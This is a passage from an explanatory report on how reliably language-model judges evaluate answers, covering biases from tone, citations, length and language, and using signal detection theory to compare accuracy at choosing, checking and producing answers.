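Tone and citations affect both kinds of judge. Claimed majorities and famous names mostly affect typed decision models, though not all of them. A claim that 90% of people preferred the worse answer changed more of these models' verdicts than a claim of 60%. As with position bias, retraining may be part of the cause. Majority claims changed 6 verdicts in 100 for Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 26 for Perplexity Decider and 27 for Clef, which are both retrained versions of it.

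Notes describing an assistant as, for example, female or a refugee changed no more verdicts than a note calling it a software engineer. The small effect therefore probably comes from the presence of any note, regardless of the identity it describes. Such artificial labels provide little evidence about how judges treat real people.

In another test, judges should have changed their verdict, because GPT-4-Turbo had replaced the reasoning in the better answer with nonsense while keeping the final result. One altered answer, for example, used unicorn horns and a dragon's scale to derive the price of a pen. GPT-3.5 Turbo overlooked such flaws in 35 cases out of 100 beyond chance, and the 2026 judges in 1 to 12. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that missing a flaw is an error of knowledge or reasoning and not a bias, which they define as a response to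 something irrelevant to the task.

### What the fall from 99% to 42% measures

Judges often reject the better answer when its tone is emotional. A typical typed decision model picked the better answer in 99% of the original pairs, but in only 42% after GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten that answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. For a typical text-writing judge of 2026, the figure fell from 97% to 30%. Fearful and sad rewrites lowered accuracy more than cheerful ones, as Ye and colleagues had also found.

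These percentages do not measure how often a judge picks the correct answer. The tone test uses CALM's fact-related set, for which GPT-4-Turbo was told to write two correct answers to each question, so a judge that rejects an answer for its angry tone should still end up with a correct one. The "worse" answer is only less clear and coherent. In the question about the pen, both answers arrive at $1, but one explains the steps plainly and the other tells the reader to slash the book's price in half "and boom, you got the mag price".

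A judge that changes its verdict after an answer is rewritten in an angry tone may not have made a mistake. Its instructions tell it to consider helpfulness and relevance as well as accuracy, and many users would prefer the other answer to a rewrite that begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" A rewrite can also make an explanation harder to follow, and Lukassen and colleagues point out that their data cannot separate the effect of tone from a loss of clarity. Some rewrites changed the verdict of nearly every text-writing judge and others changed almost none, which would make sense if only some rewrites had made the explanation less clear.

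Even so, part of the finding bears on correctness. In a further run, the researchers asked the typed decision models about each criterion separately. An emotional tone lowered an answer's probability of winning by an average of 0.26 on helpfulness and 0.25 on accuracy. Tone does not make a sum less accurate, so a verdict that is nominally about accuracy can depend on style, at least when both answers are right and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. Only mixed pairs could show whether an angry tone would also make a judge reject a correct answer in favour of a false one.

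The citation tests have a different limitation, because some of the answers they treat as worse may be just as good. These tests use the alignment set, in which the "better" answer is the one that a training dataset lists as preferred. The typical judge agreed with these labels on only about two-thirds of the original pairs.

### Which answer carries the feature

A judge's bias against a feature lowers its accuracy only when the better answer has that feature, since the same bias leads it to the right choice when the worse answer has the feature. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that favored the better answer in each case. The rows for typed decision models and current text-writing judges show medians.

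| Feature | Judge | Original pair (%) | Feature on the worse answer (%) | Feature on the better answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | Typed decision models | 99 | 100 | 42 |
| Emotional tone | Text-writing, 2026 | 97 | 99 | 30 |
| Invented citation | Typed decision models | 66 | 81 | 41 |
| Invented citation | Text-writing, 2026 | 67 | 89 | 31 |
| Invented citation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59 | 47 | 65 |
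| Padding | Typed decision models | 99 | 99 | 94 |
| Padding | Text-writing, 2026 | 97 | 98 | 85 |
| Padding | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86 | 72 | 95 |

Adding citations to the worse answers raised the accuracy of typed decision models from 66% to 81%, while adding them to the better answers lowered it to 41%, because the judges tended to choose the answer without the citation. An evaluator who tested citations only on the worse answers would wrongly conclude that they made the judges better at assessing answers. In the highway example, a judge that avoids made-up references would reject "U.S. Highway 70" solely because of its reference, and would reject "U.S. Highway 60" just as readily if that answer had one.

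GPT-3.5 Turbo rewards citations, which is the bias that Ye and colleagues set out to measure, so it does worst when the worse answer has one. All the other judges in the study now penalise invented citations to some degree. That may be sensible, because some of these citations are absurd. One attributes to Nelson Mandela, in 1994, the statement that the last step of a bird's development is leaving its nest. A test with real sources would show whether judges penalise only fabricated citations or citations in general.

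Placement also limits what the results from Zhou and colleagues can show. They took pairs with human preference labels, had Gemini 2.0 Flash add a feature to the worse answer and remove it from the better one, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro check that the better answer was still better. They then counted how many of a judge's initially correct verdicts became wrong. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this happened on only 3.1% of the pairs with citations and 5.5% of those with an emotional tone, so it seldom rewards such features. But the test could not detect a judge that penalises them, as current judges do in the other study.

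### Does length still matter?

A preference for longer answers was one of the first biases that researchers reported, and it appears in the GPT-3.5 Turbo row for padding. Adding redundant sentences to the worse answer lowered that model's accuracy from 86% to 72%, and adding them to the better answer raised it to 95%. The judges of 2026 tend to favor the unpadded answer. Padding the worse answer barely changes their accuracy, but padding the better one lowers the typical text-writing judge's accuracy by 12 points, even though the prompt includes an instruction to ignore length. Preferring the unpadded answer is defensible when both answers are correct, since padding adds no content, but it is a mistake when the unpadded answer is wrong.

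Norman and colleagues left the MT-Bench answers unchanged and calculated how strongly the difference in length between two answers correlated with the verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They concluded that length is now a small concern, but warned that they had used only one prompt and one way of measuring it.

The correlations may be this close to zero because the measure hardly responds to length, which is another reason for caution. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would often produce a correlation of 0.01 or 0.02 between two unrelated quantities, yet 17 of the 21 judges had correlations below 0.005. The judges saw the same answers and often agreed, so these are not 21 independent results. A correlation across all pairs can also hide opposite effects, such as when a judge rewards detail in some answers and penalises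 padding in others.

Zhou and colleagues found much larger effects. When they lengthened the worse answer and shortened the better one, the seven general-purpose models they tested changed 11% to 66% of their initially correct verdicts to wrong ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed the smallest share and GPT-3.5 Turbo the largest, while DeepSeek-R1 changed 22.5% and o4-mini 30.5%. None of the models is newer than 2025.

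Two features of this test raise the rates. Shortening the better answer may remove some of what made it better, even if Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred it. The test also didn't repeat the original prompt for comparison, and the rate covers only verdicts that were right at first, so every random change counts as harm. The harm can look much smaller when changes in both directions are counted. Across all twelve tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones but also 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones, a net loss of 93 in 4,504. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, a difference that chance cannot explain.

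GPT-3.5 Turbo favored longer answers across the studies. Whether newer judges do so depends on what the extra words contain and whether the other answer has lost detail, so no single figure for "length bias" applies to every test.

### Wrong answers in a more elaborate style

Features other than length can make an answer look more thorough. Zhou and colleagues also gave the worse answer more attractive formatting, such as headings and bold text, and their four strongest general-purpose judges then reversed 12% to 22% of their correct verdicts. A more confident tone reversed 6% to 12%. Models trained specifically for judging were often easier to mislead. Adding specific-looking details, such as extra decimal places, misled Auto-J on 75% of the pairs it had judged correctly, compared with 1.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

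RM-Bench offers a better test of correctness, because many of its pairs differ by a subtle error in content. Each answer comes in three styles, which gives nine combinations per question. Li and colleagues had three judges assess all nine for 500 questions, in both orders. When the two answers had the same style, JEV was right 85.4% of the time. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, its accuracy fell to 76.6%, while GPT-6's fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. The reward model Skywork did worst on the mismatched pairs, with 70.6%.

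The effect can also work in JEV's favour. On chat questions, JEV scored 10 points higher than GPT-6 when the better answer was more elaborate, and 9 points lower when the worse answer was. A test in which the better answers tend to be more elaborate would therefore inflate JEV's score. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, JEV trailed GPT-6 most on mathematics (23 points) and code (22 points), but by less than a point on harmful requests that a model should refuse.

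On the JudgeBench pairs whose answers differ noticeably in length, JEV picked the longer answer 46% of the time, so it has no general preference for longer text. Something other than length in the elaborate style, such as the formatting or the level of detail, seems to mislead it.

### Answers in different languages

A judge may also treat a correct answer differently because of its language. *Fairness or Fluency?* tested this with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects. Professional translators had translated the questions into 14 languages. Each pair consisted of the correct option and a wrong one, so unlike most of the pairs in CALM, these test whether the judge finds the right answer.

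When both answers were in the same language, the seven judges, which included GPT-5.1, were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some scored close to chance. The amount of training text available in each language cannot be the only reason, because judges did better in Italian than in Japanese or Chinese. The gaps between languages were smallest in subjects such as mathematics and engineering and larger in psychology, business and economics.

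The researchers then put one answer in English and the other in another language. They measured the preference for English as

accuracy when the correct answer is in English − accuracy when the correct answer is in the other language.

If a judge scored 90% when the correct answer was in English and the wrong one in another language, and 70% when the languages were swapped (invented figures), its preference for English would be 20 points. Poor understanding of the other language should lower accuracy in both cases, whereas a preference for English raises it in the first and lowers it in the second. When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer whether or not it was correct. When the question was in the other language, the results varied. Aya Expanse 32B still nearly always favoured English, while M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained for multilingual judging, usually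 favoured the language of the question.

English text is often more predictable to a language model than text in other languages, so a judge's preference for English answers could be another case of the preference for predictable text that may explain self-preference. The data only partly support this. For M-Prometheus-14B, less predictable answers were somewhat less likely to win, with a correlation of −0.3 to −0.4. But among pairs with the same difference in predictability, the judge still favoured an English answer more when its rival was in Chinese than when both were in English.

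### Do these features matter only when the judge is unsure?

A reassuring theory is that irrelevant features affect a judge's choice only when it can't tell which answer is correct. For example, a judge able to identify a road as U.S. Highway 60 would ignore an invented reference.

Much of the evidence suggests that these features mislead a judge mainly when it is unsure which answer is correct. Like answer order, most of the features that Lukassen and colleagues tested mainly reversed close verdicts, and each additional 0.1 of probability in the original verdict roughly halved the odds of a reversal. In the RM-Bench results, a misleading style hardly affected GPT-6, which was better at finding the errors. It hurt JEV most on mathematics and code, where JEV has the most trouble working out the answer.

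Ye and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for finding larger effects on the alignment set than on the fact-related set. They suggested that a judge is harder to mislead when the two answers clearly differ in quality. Their comparison is weak evidence, because they tested different features on the two sets. Emotional tone, which they tested on the fact-related set, had one of the largest effects.

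The results for tone and citations are harder to reconcile with the theory. Among verdicts that a typed decision model had given with a probability above 0.9, Lukassen and colleagues found that giving the better answer an emotional tone still reversed about half, and an invented citation reversed 14%. The result for tone may still be consistent with the theory, because those judges were confident about which of two correct answers was clearer and had no knowledge of a wrong answer to keep them from changing their verdict.

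The RM-Bench results are harder to dismiss, because its pairs include errors of fact, calculation and code. Among verdicts with a probability of at least 0.9, averaged over both orders, JEV was wrong on 1.5% when the correct answer was the more elaborate one and 7.9% when the wrong answer was. Style can therefore lead a judge to assign a high probability to a wrong verdict, and an evaluator who checks only the uncertain verdicts will miss those errors.

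None of these studies ran a direct test, which would mean first asking the judge each question without any answers, to find out what it knows, and then adding a misleading feature to the wrong answer in a mixed pair. Zhou and colleagues provide an indirect check by comparing judges of equal ability. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B both scored 83% on the original pairs. After the researchers added misleading features, one model changed 11% of its correct verdicts to wrong ones and the other changed 23%.

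## Does picking the correct answer show that a model can check or give one?

Given the question about Zilpo Road, a model can choose between "U.S. Highway 60" and "U.S. Highway 70", check one of those answers shown alone, or answer without seeing any candidates. Pairwise accuracy measures only the first of these, but most users either have a single answer and want to know whether to trust it, or have no answer yet.

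### Why choosing is usually the easiest

In a mixed pair, one answer is correct, so a judge can find it by ruling out the other. A judge whose only relevant information is that U.S. Highway 70 runs nowhere near Morehead can still pick Highway 60, but it could not confirm Highway 60 if shown that answer alone, or produce it unaided.

Comparing two answers to the same question also cancels out the question's difficulty. A judge may score every answer about obscure Kentucky roads low and every answer about capital cities high, but this doesn't affect its choice within a pair, which depends only on the difference between the two scores. When the same judge checks single answers against a fixed pass mark, it may reject correct answers about roads and accept wrong ones about capitals.

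A random guess is right half the time when a model picks between two answers. The same is true when the model checks single answers, if half of them are correct, but a guess at an open question is almost never right.

Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, shows how a judge can be poor at scoring answers but still useful for comparing them. A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 480 answers one at a time, and GPT-5 scored the same answers to provide a reference. The small model gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of them, and its scores correlated with GPT-5's at only 0.39. But when it gave two answers different scores, its ranking matched GPT-5's in 73.6% of pairs. Most of those pairs combined answers to different prompts. In 26 pairs of answers to the same prompt, the rankings matched 84.6% of the time, although 18 of these pairs included an answer from a deliberately unhelpful model. The scores measured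 general quality, so this is only indirect evidence about correctness.

### From 90% at choosing to 82% at checking

Signal detection theory can be used to convert a model's accuracy at picking between two answers into its accuracy at checking a single answer, or the reverse. Psychologists use the theory to measure an observer's ability to tell two things apart separately from the observer's tendency to say yes. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) collects the standard formulas, which researchers now apply to language models.

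Suppose a judge gives each answer an internal score for how correct it looks. Correct answers score higher on average, but the scores vary, so some wrong answers score higher than some correct ones. Assume that both groups of scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, which we use as the unit. The distance between the two averages is the judge's sensitivity, *d′*. If we set zero midway between them, correct answers average *d′*/2 and wrong ones average −*d′*/2.

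When the judge checks a single answer, it accepts the answer if the score exceeds a threshold *c*. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same model for a memory test, in which people say whether they have seen an item before. In terms of answers, it gives

P(accept | correct) = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*) and P(accept | wrong) = Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*),

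where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. A judge with a high threshold rejects more wrong answers but also more correct ones. An unbiased judge puts the threshold halfway between the averages, at *c* = 0. It then accepts a share Φ(*d′*/2) of the correct answers and rejects the same share of the wrong ones, so its accuracy is

Φ(*d′*/2).

With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, no other threshold gives a higher accuracy.

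When the judge chooses, it compares the two scores and picks the higher one, so it needs no threshold. The difference between the scores has an average of *d′*. Its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of two independent scores add up. The correct answer therefore wins with probability

Φ(*d′*/√2).

If a judge is right on 90% of mixed pairs, *d′*/√2 is 1.28, since Φ(1.28) is 0.90, so *d′* is 1.81. Half of that is 0.91, and Φ(0.91) is 0.82. The judge can therefore be right at most about 82% of the time when it checks single answers.

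| Accuracy at choosing (%) | Sensitivity *d′* | Best accuracy at checking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.36 | 57 |
| 70 | 0.74 | 64 |
| 80 | 1.19 | 72 |
| 90 | 1.81 | 82 |
| 95 | 2.33 | 88 |
| 99 | 3.29 | 95 |

The difference looks larger when the judge has to check both answers in a pair separately. If it is right about 82% of the answers, it accepts the correct answer and rejects the wrong one in 67% of pairs. It gives both answers the same verdict in 30% of pairs and gets both wrong in 3%. When it has to choose between two answers that it would have accepted or rejected together, it can still use the small difference in their scores.

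The conversion is closely linked to the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of correct answers a judge accepts against the share of wrong answers it accepts, at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is 0.5 for a judge that cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones and 1 for a perfect judge. This area equals the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one, which is how often an unbiased judge picks the correct answer from such a pair. *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* describes the same relationship for an observer who compares two nerve responses.

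The link between pairwise accuracy and the area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on the shape of the distributions, but the 82% figure assumes they are normal. Researchers usually calculate the area from answers to many different questions, while a pairwise test compares answers to the same question. Differences in difficulty between questions can therefore make the area smaller than the pairwise accuracy.

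### Where the conversion breaks down

The formulas assume that the judge's two scores vary independently, which is often false. If ρ is the correlation between the random parts of the scores, the accuracy at choosing becomes

Φ(*d′*/√(2(1 − ρ))).

If a judge scores all answers to hard questions too low, its errors on the two answers are positively correlated. With ρ = 0.5, a judge that chooses correctly 90% of the time checks correctly only 74% of the time. A judge that wrongly believes the road is Highway 70 scores that answer too high and Highway 60 too low, so its errors are negatively correlated. At the extreme of ρ = −1, the second answer adds no information, and the judge is right 90% of the time at both tasks.

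A judge that works out its own answer before reading the candidates comes close to that extreme. Suppose it solves 80% of the questions on its own and otherwise reaches an answer that matches neither candidate. On mixed pairs, it has to guess for the other 20% and gets half of those right, so it scores 90%. When it checks single answers, it accepts the correct answer to 80% of the questions and rejects every wrong answer, so its accuracy is also 90% if half of the answers are correct. For models that reason at length, accuracy may therefore drop less from choosing to checking than the table suggests.

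The assumption of equal spread also fails in practice. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested it with two small instruction-trained models and one base model on 8,000 factual questions, scoring each model's answers by the average probability it gave to their words. In all 42 combinations of model, question set and setting, scores varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones.

*Forgetting in visual working memory* gives a formula for the area under the curve when the spreads differ:

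*A* = Φ(*b*/√(1 + *k*²)).

Here *k* and *b* are the slope and intercept of the ROC curve after converting both axes to normal scores, which makes the curve a straight line. When the spreads are equal, *k* = 1 and *b* = *d′*, and the formula reduces to Φ(*d′*/√2). Cacioli's instruction-trained models had slopes of roughly 0.5 to 0.65. With a slope of 0.6, a judge that is 90% accurate at choosing is 83% accurate at checking with the best threshold, so unequal spread by itself barely changes the result. But it does make the errors uneven. At that threshold, the judge rejects about 90% of the wrong answers and accepts only 77% of the correct ones.

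Changing the task has a much larger effect. In Cacioli's forced-choice test, Llama 3 8B Instruct picked the correct answer from four options 97.5% of the time, which corresponds to about 99% with two options. But when the model answered questions itself, its score was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one in only about 77% of cases. The researcher had selected the wrong options in the first test, while those in the second were the model's own mistakes. The second test also used different questions, and its automatic marking missed about 30% of the correct answers. Using the 99% figure to predict the second result without accounting for these differences would have greatly overestimated this model's performance.

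*UHGEval* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2023), an early study, tested choosing and checking on the same material. Five Chinese language models continued news articles, without being asked to make anything up. GPT-4 marked unsupported keywords in the continuations and people verified its marks, which left 5,141 hallucinated continuations. Eleven models then either chose between a hallucinated continuation and a sound one, or checked a single continuation.

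Seven of the eleven models were more accurate at choosing, but the average gain was under two points and most scores were close to 50%. One version of GPT-4 scored 57.4% at checking and 60.4% at choosing, almost exactly what the formula predicts. An earlier version also scored 57.4% at checking but only 55.2% at choosing. Liang and colleagues suggest that a contrasting option reduces how much a model has to recall. Their data support this as a tendency among weak models, though individual models can depart from it.

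### What 82% means when most answers are correct

A judge with 82% accuracy can be wrong about most of the answers it flags. Suppose a model has written 1,000 answers, 100 of them hallucinated, and the judge is right 82% of the time on both hallucinated and correct answers. It would flag 82 hallucinated answers and 162 correct ones, so only about 34% of the flagged answers would be hallucinated.

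| | Hallucinated | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the answer | 82 | 162 | 244 |
| Judge accepts the answer | 18 | 738 | 756 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 82 of the 244 flagged answers are hallucinated, or about a third. False alarms outnumber real finds because there are nine times as many correct answers to misjudge. In general, if a share π of the answers is hallucinated, and the judge flags a share *h* of those and a share *f* of the correct ones, the share of flagged answers that are really hallucinated is

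π*h* / (π*h* + (1 − π)*f*).

The check still helps, because it reduces the share of hallucinated answers from 10% to 2.4% among those it accepts. Whether this justifies 162 false alarms depends on what happens to flagged answers. If a person looks them up, the false alarms waste some time, but if a program deletes them, users lose 18% of the correct answers.

The judge could also flag fewer answers. With the same sensitivity but a threshold that minimizes its total errors, it would flag about 53 answers, 38 of them hallucinated. Its overall accuracy would rise from 82% to 92%, but it would miss 62 of the 100 hallucinated answers. A program that accepts every answer would be 90% accurate here and find none of them, so overall accuracy is a poor guide when wrong answers are rare.

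The same problem arises when most answers are wrong. Kulkarni and colleagues found that two older automatic measures had labelled every answer in two dialogue datasets as hallucinated. Most of the answers were hallucinated, so the measures agreed with much better detectors and looked more capable than they were. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of hallucinated answers that a judge flags and the share of other answers that it accepts, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

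### How well current models check single answers

In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared five typed decision models with GPT-6 Sol, a text-writing model from OpenAI, on five kinds of error. They measured balanced accuracy on 9,852 items in October 2026. GPT-6 Sol's scores ranged from 77.1% on contradictions within a text to 82.7% when an answer had to agree with a supplied source.

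The results for individual datasets vary more than that range suggests. "Sound" in the table means that the text lacks the kind of error in question, although it may contain another kind.

| Error to find | Dataset | Balanced accuracy (%) | Texts with the error missed (%) | Sound texts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | FAVABench | 67.3 | 17 | 48 |
| Contradicts known facts | HADTest | 80.4 | 28 | 12 |
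| Invented or unverifiable claim | FAVABench | 68.4 | 41 | 22 |
| Invented or unverifiable claim | HADTest | 92.6 | 8 | 7 |
| Conflicts with the source or lacks its support | RAGTruth | 82.7 | 6 | 29 |
| Contradicts itself | ContraDoc | 77.7 | 31 | 13 |
| Contradicts itself | ROSCOE | 65.2 | 63 | 7 |
| Breaks an instruction | IF-RewardBench | 78.9 | 14 | 28 |

GPT-6 Sol did much better at finding factual errors in HADTest than in FAVABench. In HADTest, GPT-4o planted a single error in each faulty answer, while FAVABench contains mistakes that ChatGPT and Llama models made on their own. Planted errors may be easier to notice, so the HADTest figures may overstate how well the model finds natural ones. The datasets also differ in other ways, including how annotators labelled them.

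The pooled score for factual contradictions, 81.6%, is higher than the score on either dataset. This is possible because most of the faulty answers came from FAVABench, where GPT-6 Sol flagged many answers, and most of the sound ones came from HADTest, where it flagged few. This difference in flagging rates raises the pooled score, which therefore overstates how well the model finds such errors within either dataset.

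Real data from HADTest also show the effect of rare errors. In its test of factual contradictions, 120 of the 1,244 answers contained one, close to the hypothetical 10%. Based on the rates in the table, GPT-6 Sol flagged about 86 of these and about 135 answers without a contradiction, so only about 39% of its flags were right. For invented claims, where it did much better, about 62% of its flags were right.

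Two judges can have the same balanced accuracy and make opposite mistakes. On RAGTruth, GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity Decider both scored 82.7%. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the hallucinated answers and flagged 28.8% of the sound ones, while Perplexity Decider missed 31.5% and flagged 3.2%. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the formulas that separate ability from threshold. If *H* is the share of sound answers that a judge accepts, *F* is the share of hallucinated answers that it accepts, and *z* is the inverse of Φ, then

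*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))/2.

For GPT-6 Sol, *d′* is 2.1 and *c* is 0.5, so it accepts an answer only on strong evidence. For Perplexity Decider, *d′* is 2.3 and *c* is −0.7, so it accepts answers readily. If the assumptions held, halfway thresholds (*c* = 0) would raise their accuracies to about 86% and 88%, and they would pick the correct answer in 93% and 95% of mixed pairs. These are estimates, because Liu and colleagues did not test pairs. They illustrate how a pairwise test would hide the main difference between the judges, which is their threshold for accepting an answer, because choosing between two answers does not involve that threshold.

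The strongest current judges score 93% or more on JudgeBench, which converts to at least 85% at checking a single answer. GPT-6 Sol's lower scores here do not show that the conversion is wrong, because Liu and colleagues used different questions and asked for a verdict with probabilities and no explanation. GPT-6 Sol's probabilities would not have helped much to find the doubtful verdicts, because it gave a probability of at least 0.9 to 88% of its verdicts, including 69% of the wrong ones.

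### Can a model that picks the answer also produce it?

Answer options can contain clues that let a model pick the correct one without seeing the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick correct answers from the options alone. It was right 83% of the time on the two-option version of TruthfulQA. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, many of them written by GPT-4 Turbo, it scored 41%, four times chance.

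This result shows that the correct and wrong options differ systematically, perhaps in wording or level of detail. But the small model was trained on other questions from the same collections, so the result does not show that ordinary judges use these differences as shortcuts.

Chandak and colleagues also compared choosing, checking and answering on difficult mathematics problems. In the first test, Qwen2.5-7B picked an answer from a list of options. In the second, it saw each option alone and had to accept the correct one and reject the others. In the third, it answered without options, and a program compared its answer with the known solution.

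The model did much better at choosing the correct answer than at producing one. The researchers used Scott's π, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to Cohen's kappa, to measure whether it succeeded on the same problems in both tasks. The value was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement. On 85% of the problems where it succeeded at only one task, the model picked the correct option but could not produce the answer unaided.

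Checking every option gave an overall score of about 50%, close to the 52% for answering. But agreement between the two was only 0.43, so despite the similar averages, the model often succeeded at one task and failed at the other on the same problem. Checking every option is also a strict test, because the model must accept the correct option and reject all the others. A judge that is right 82% of the time on each option, independently, would get all four right on only 45% of four-option questions.

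Larger models showed the gap too. When the researchers removed the options from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores of models from several developers fell by over 20%, and the best score was 60%. They used only questions that people considered answerable without options, so vague questions probably don't explain the drop. Current models score higher than these 2025 models, but the researchers' reason for expecting a gap still applies: telling a correct answer from a few wrong ones is easier than producing it.

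Choosing is not always easier than answering, however. In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), models wrote several answers to each question and then picked the best of their own. In 54 of 56 experiments, their picks were not reliably better than answers drawn at random from the same sets. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on school mathematics problems was 93.6% with random draws and 94.3% with its own picks, and on trivia questions it was 79.9% and 80.1%. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 37.1% with random draws to 20.2% with its own picks.

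This result may be compatible with the high scores on mixed pairs, because the sets of answers were different. Many sets would have contained only correct or only wrong answers, so the judge's choice could not affect the score. Suppose that all of a model's answers are correct on 75% of the questions, all are wrong on 15%, and half are correct on the remaining 10%. A random answer is right 80% of the time. A judge that chooses correctly on 70% of the mixed sets raises this to only 82%, and a perfect judge raises it to 85%. A judge can therefore choose fairly well and still produce only a small gain, although this cannot explain scores that fell.

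The wrong answers were also harder to dismiss because the same model had generated them. Jiang and colleagues tested this by substituting easier wrong answers. They used correct answers to other questions for the trivia, and wrong results multiplied or divided by 100 for the mathematics problems. Choosing then beat answering by a wide margin on the trivia questions, and accuracy at choosing also improved on the mathematics problems. A pairwise score, unlike a score for unaided answering, therefore depends on which wrong answers the test builder supplies.

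A model may be worse at choosing between two answers than at producing one. GPT-4 solved the book problem when given only the question, but accepted a wrong total when it was also given two candidate answers. Choosing wrongly from a pair therefore doesn't prove that a model can't solve the problem.

Checking an answer can also be easier or harder than giving one. Anyone can check by multiplication that 8,051 is 83 times 97, but finding those factors takes longer. A plain fact, such as a highway number, usually has no such shortcut, so a model needs much the same knowledge to confirm it as to give it. Liang and colleagues ranked writing a continuation as the least demanding task in *UHGEval* and checking as the most demanding. Their scores for writing measured word overlap and similarity with the original article, so the scores cannot show whether models were more accurate at writing or at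 checking.

### What does a choice mean when both answers are wrong?

If the two answers are "U.S. Highway 70" and "U.S. Highway 95", a judge that must choose will name one of them even if both are wrong. At best, its verdict means that the chosen answer looks less wrong than the other. If a typed decision model gave Highway 70 a probability of, say, 0.95, that would express a strong preference over Highway 95, not a 95% chance that Highway 70 is correct, because the probabilities have to add up to 1 over the available options.

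Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's confidence in its choice indicates whether the chosen answer is correct. Google's PaLM 2 wrote four answers to each TruthfulQA question and picked one. Its picks were right 58.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% when the researchers selected the answer with the highest probability per word under the model. But the model's confidence was higher for a correct pick than for a wrong one only 53% of the time, where 50% is chance.

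When PaLM 2 instead checked each answer separately and took the one with the highest score, 59.1% of the selected answers were correct, and the score ranked correct selections above wrong ones 74% of the time. The researchers call this ranking ability calibration, although the word more often means that stated probabilities match how often a model is right. GPT-3, an older model, selected correct answers more often by choosing (72.2%) than by checking (67.8%), but with either method its scores separated correct selections from wrong ones no better than chance. Another language model marked the answers, so all these figures contain some marking errors.

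Adding "None of the above" to the list lets a judge reject every candidate. When the researchers used PaLM 2's probability for this option as the measure of doubt, correct picks ranked above wrong ones 73% of the time instead of 53%, and accuracy was almost unchanged at 58.1%. They also had the model choose an answer first and then check that answer alone. With this method, the ranking figure was 74%, or 75% with the extra option.

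When all the candidates are wrong, a judge that checks only the winner is more likely to accept a wrong answer than one that checks a single answer, because it has already selected the most convincing candidate. In the signal detection example, a judge with a *d′* of 1.81 accepts 18% of wrong answers when each is checked singly. If it first picks the better of two wrong answers, it accepts the winner 33% of the time, and if it picks the best of four, it does so 55% of the time. These figures assume that the scores vary independently and that the judge uses the same scores for choosing and checking. A stricter threshold can reduce these errors, but it will also reject more correct answers.

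Pairwise accuracy also overstates or understates how often a judge's pick is correct outside a test of mixed pairs. Suppose that two models each answer 60% of the questions correctly and that their errors are independent. Both answers are then right in 36% of the pairs, exactly one is right in 48%, and both are wrong in 16%. A judge with 90% accuracy on the mixed pairs ends up with a correct answer 79% of the time. If each model were right on 90% of the questions, the figure would be 97%. The judge is the same in both cases, and only the quality of the candidates has changed. (How verdicts on same-status pairs affect rankings is a separate question.)

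### Long answers that are partly true

A long answer rarely fits the labels "correct" and "wrong". If each statement in a 20-statement answer independently has a 3% chance of being false, the answer has only a 54% chance of being entirely true. In about a fifth of pairs of such answers, both would contain an error.

Suppose one answer makes 20 statements, another makes five, and each contains one false statement. The longer answer has a lower share of errors, but both have the same number. One error might be a wrong middle initial and the other a dangerous dose of a drug. A judge that must pick the "correct" answer has to decide whether the share, number or severity of errors matters, and readers cannot tell from the verdict how it decided. If the instructions ask for the answer with fewer false statements, or the less harmful one, the verdict has a definite meaning, but it still does not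 show that the chosen answer is true.

Checking a single answer poses a similar problem. Liu and colleagues count a response as hallucinated if it contains at least one error of the kind in question, even if the rest is true, and a lone error is easy to miss. On RAGTruth, Perplexity Decider flagged 96% of the responses with three or more marked errors but only 57% of those with one. GPT-6 Sol flagged 91% of the responses with one error, but it also flagged 29% of those with none.

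Evaluators can instead split an answer into statements and check each one. In *UHGEval*, GPT-4 was about 70% accurate on keywords and 57% on whole continuations, which suggests that smaller units are easier to judge. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-4, because it proposed the keyword labels, which people then verified. Most of the other models were close to 50% on both.

Splitting an answer into statements also gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of true statements and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one statement in 64% of answers made up of 20 true statements. Evaluators who reject an answer after a single flag would therefore discard most of these correct answers. If they instead report each flagged statement, a reader can check those few claims and keep the rest of the answer.

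## Do rankings built from pairwise verdicts match rankings by accuracy?

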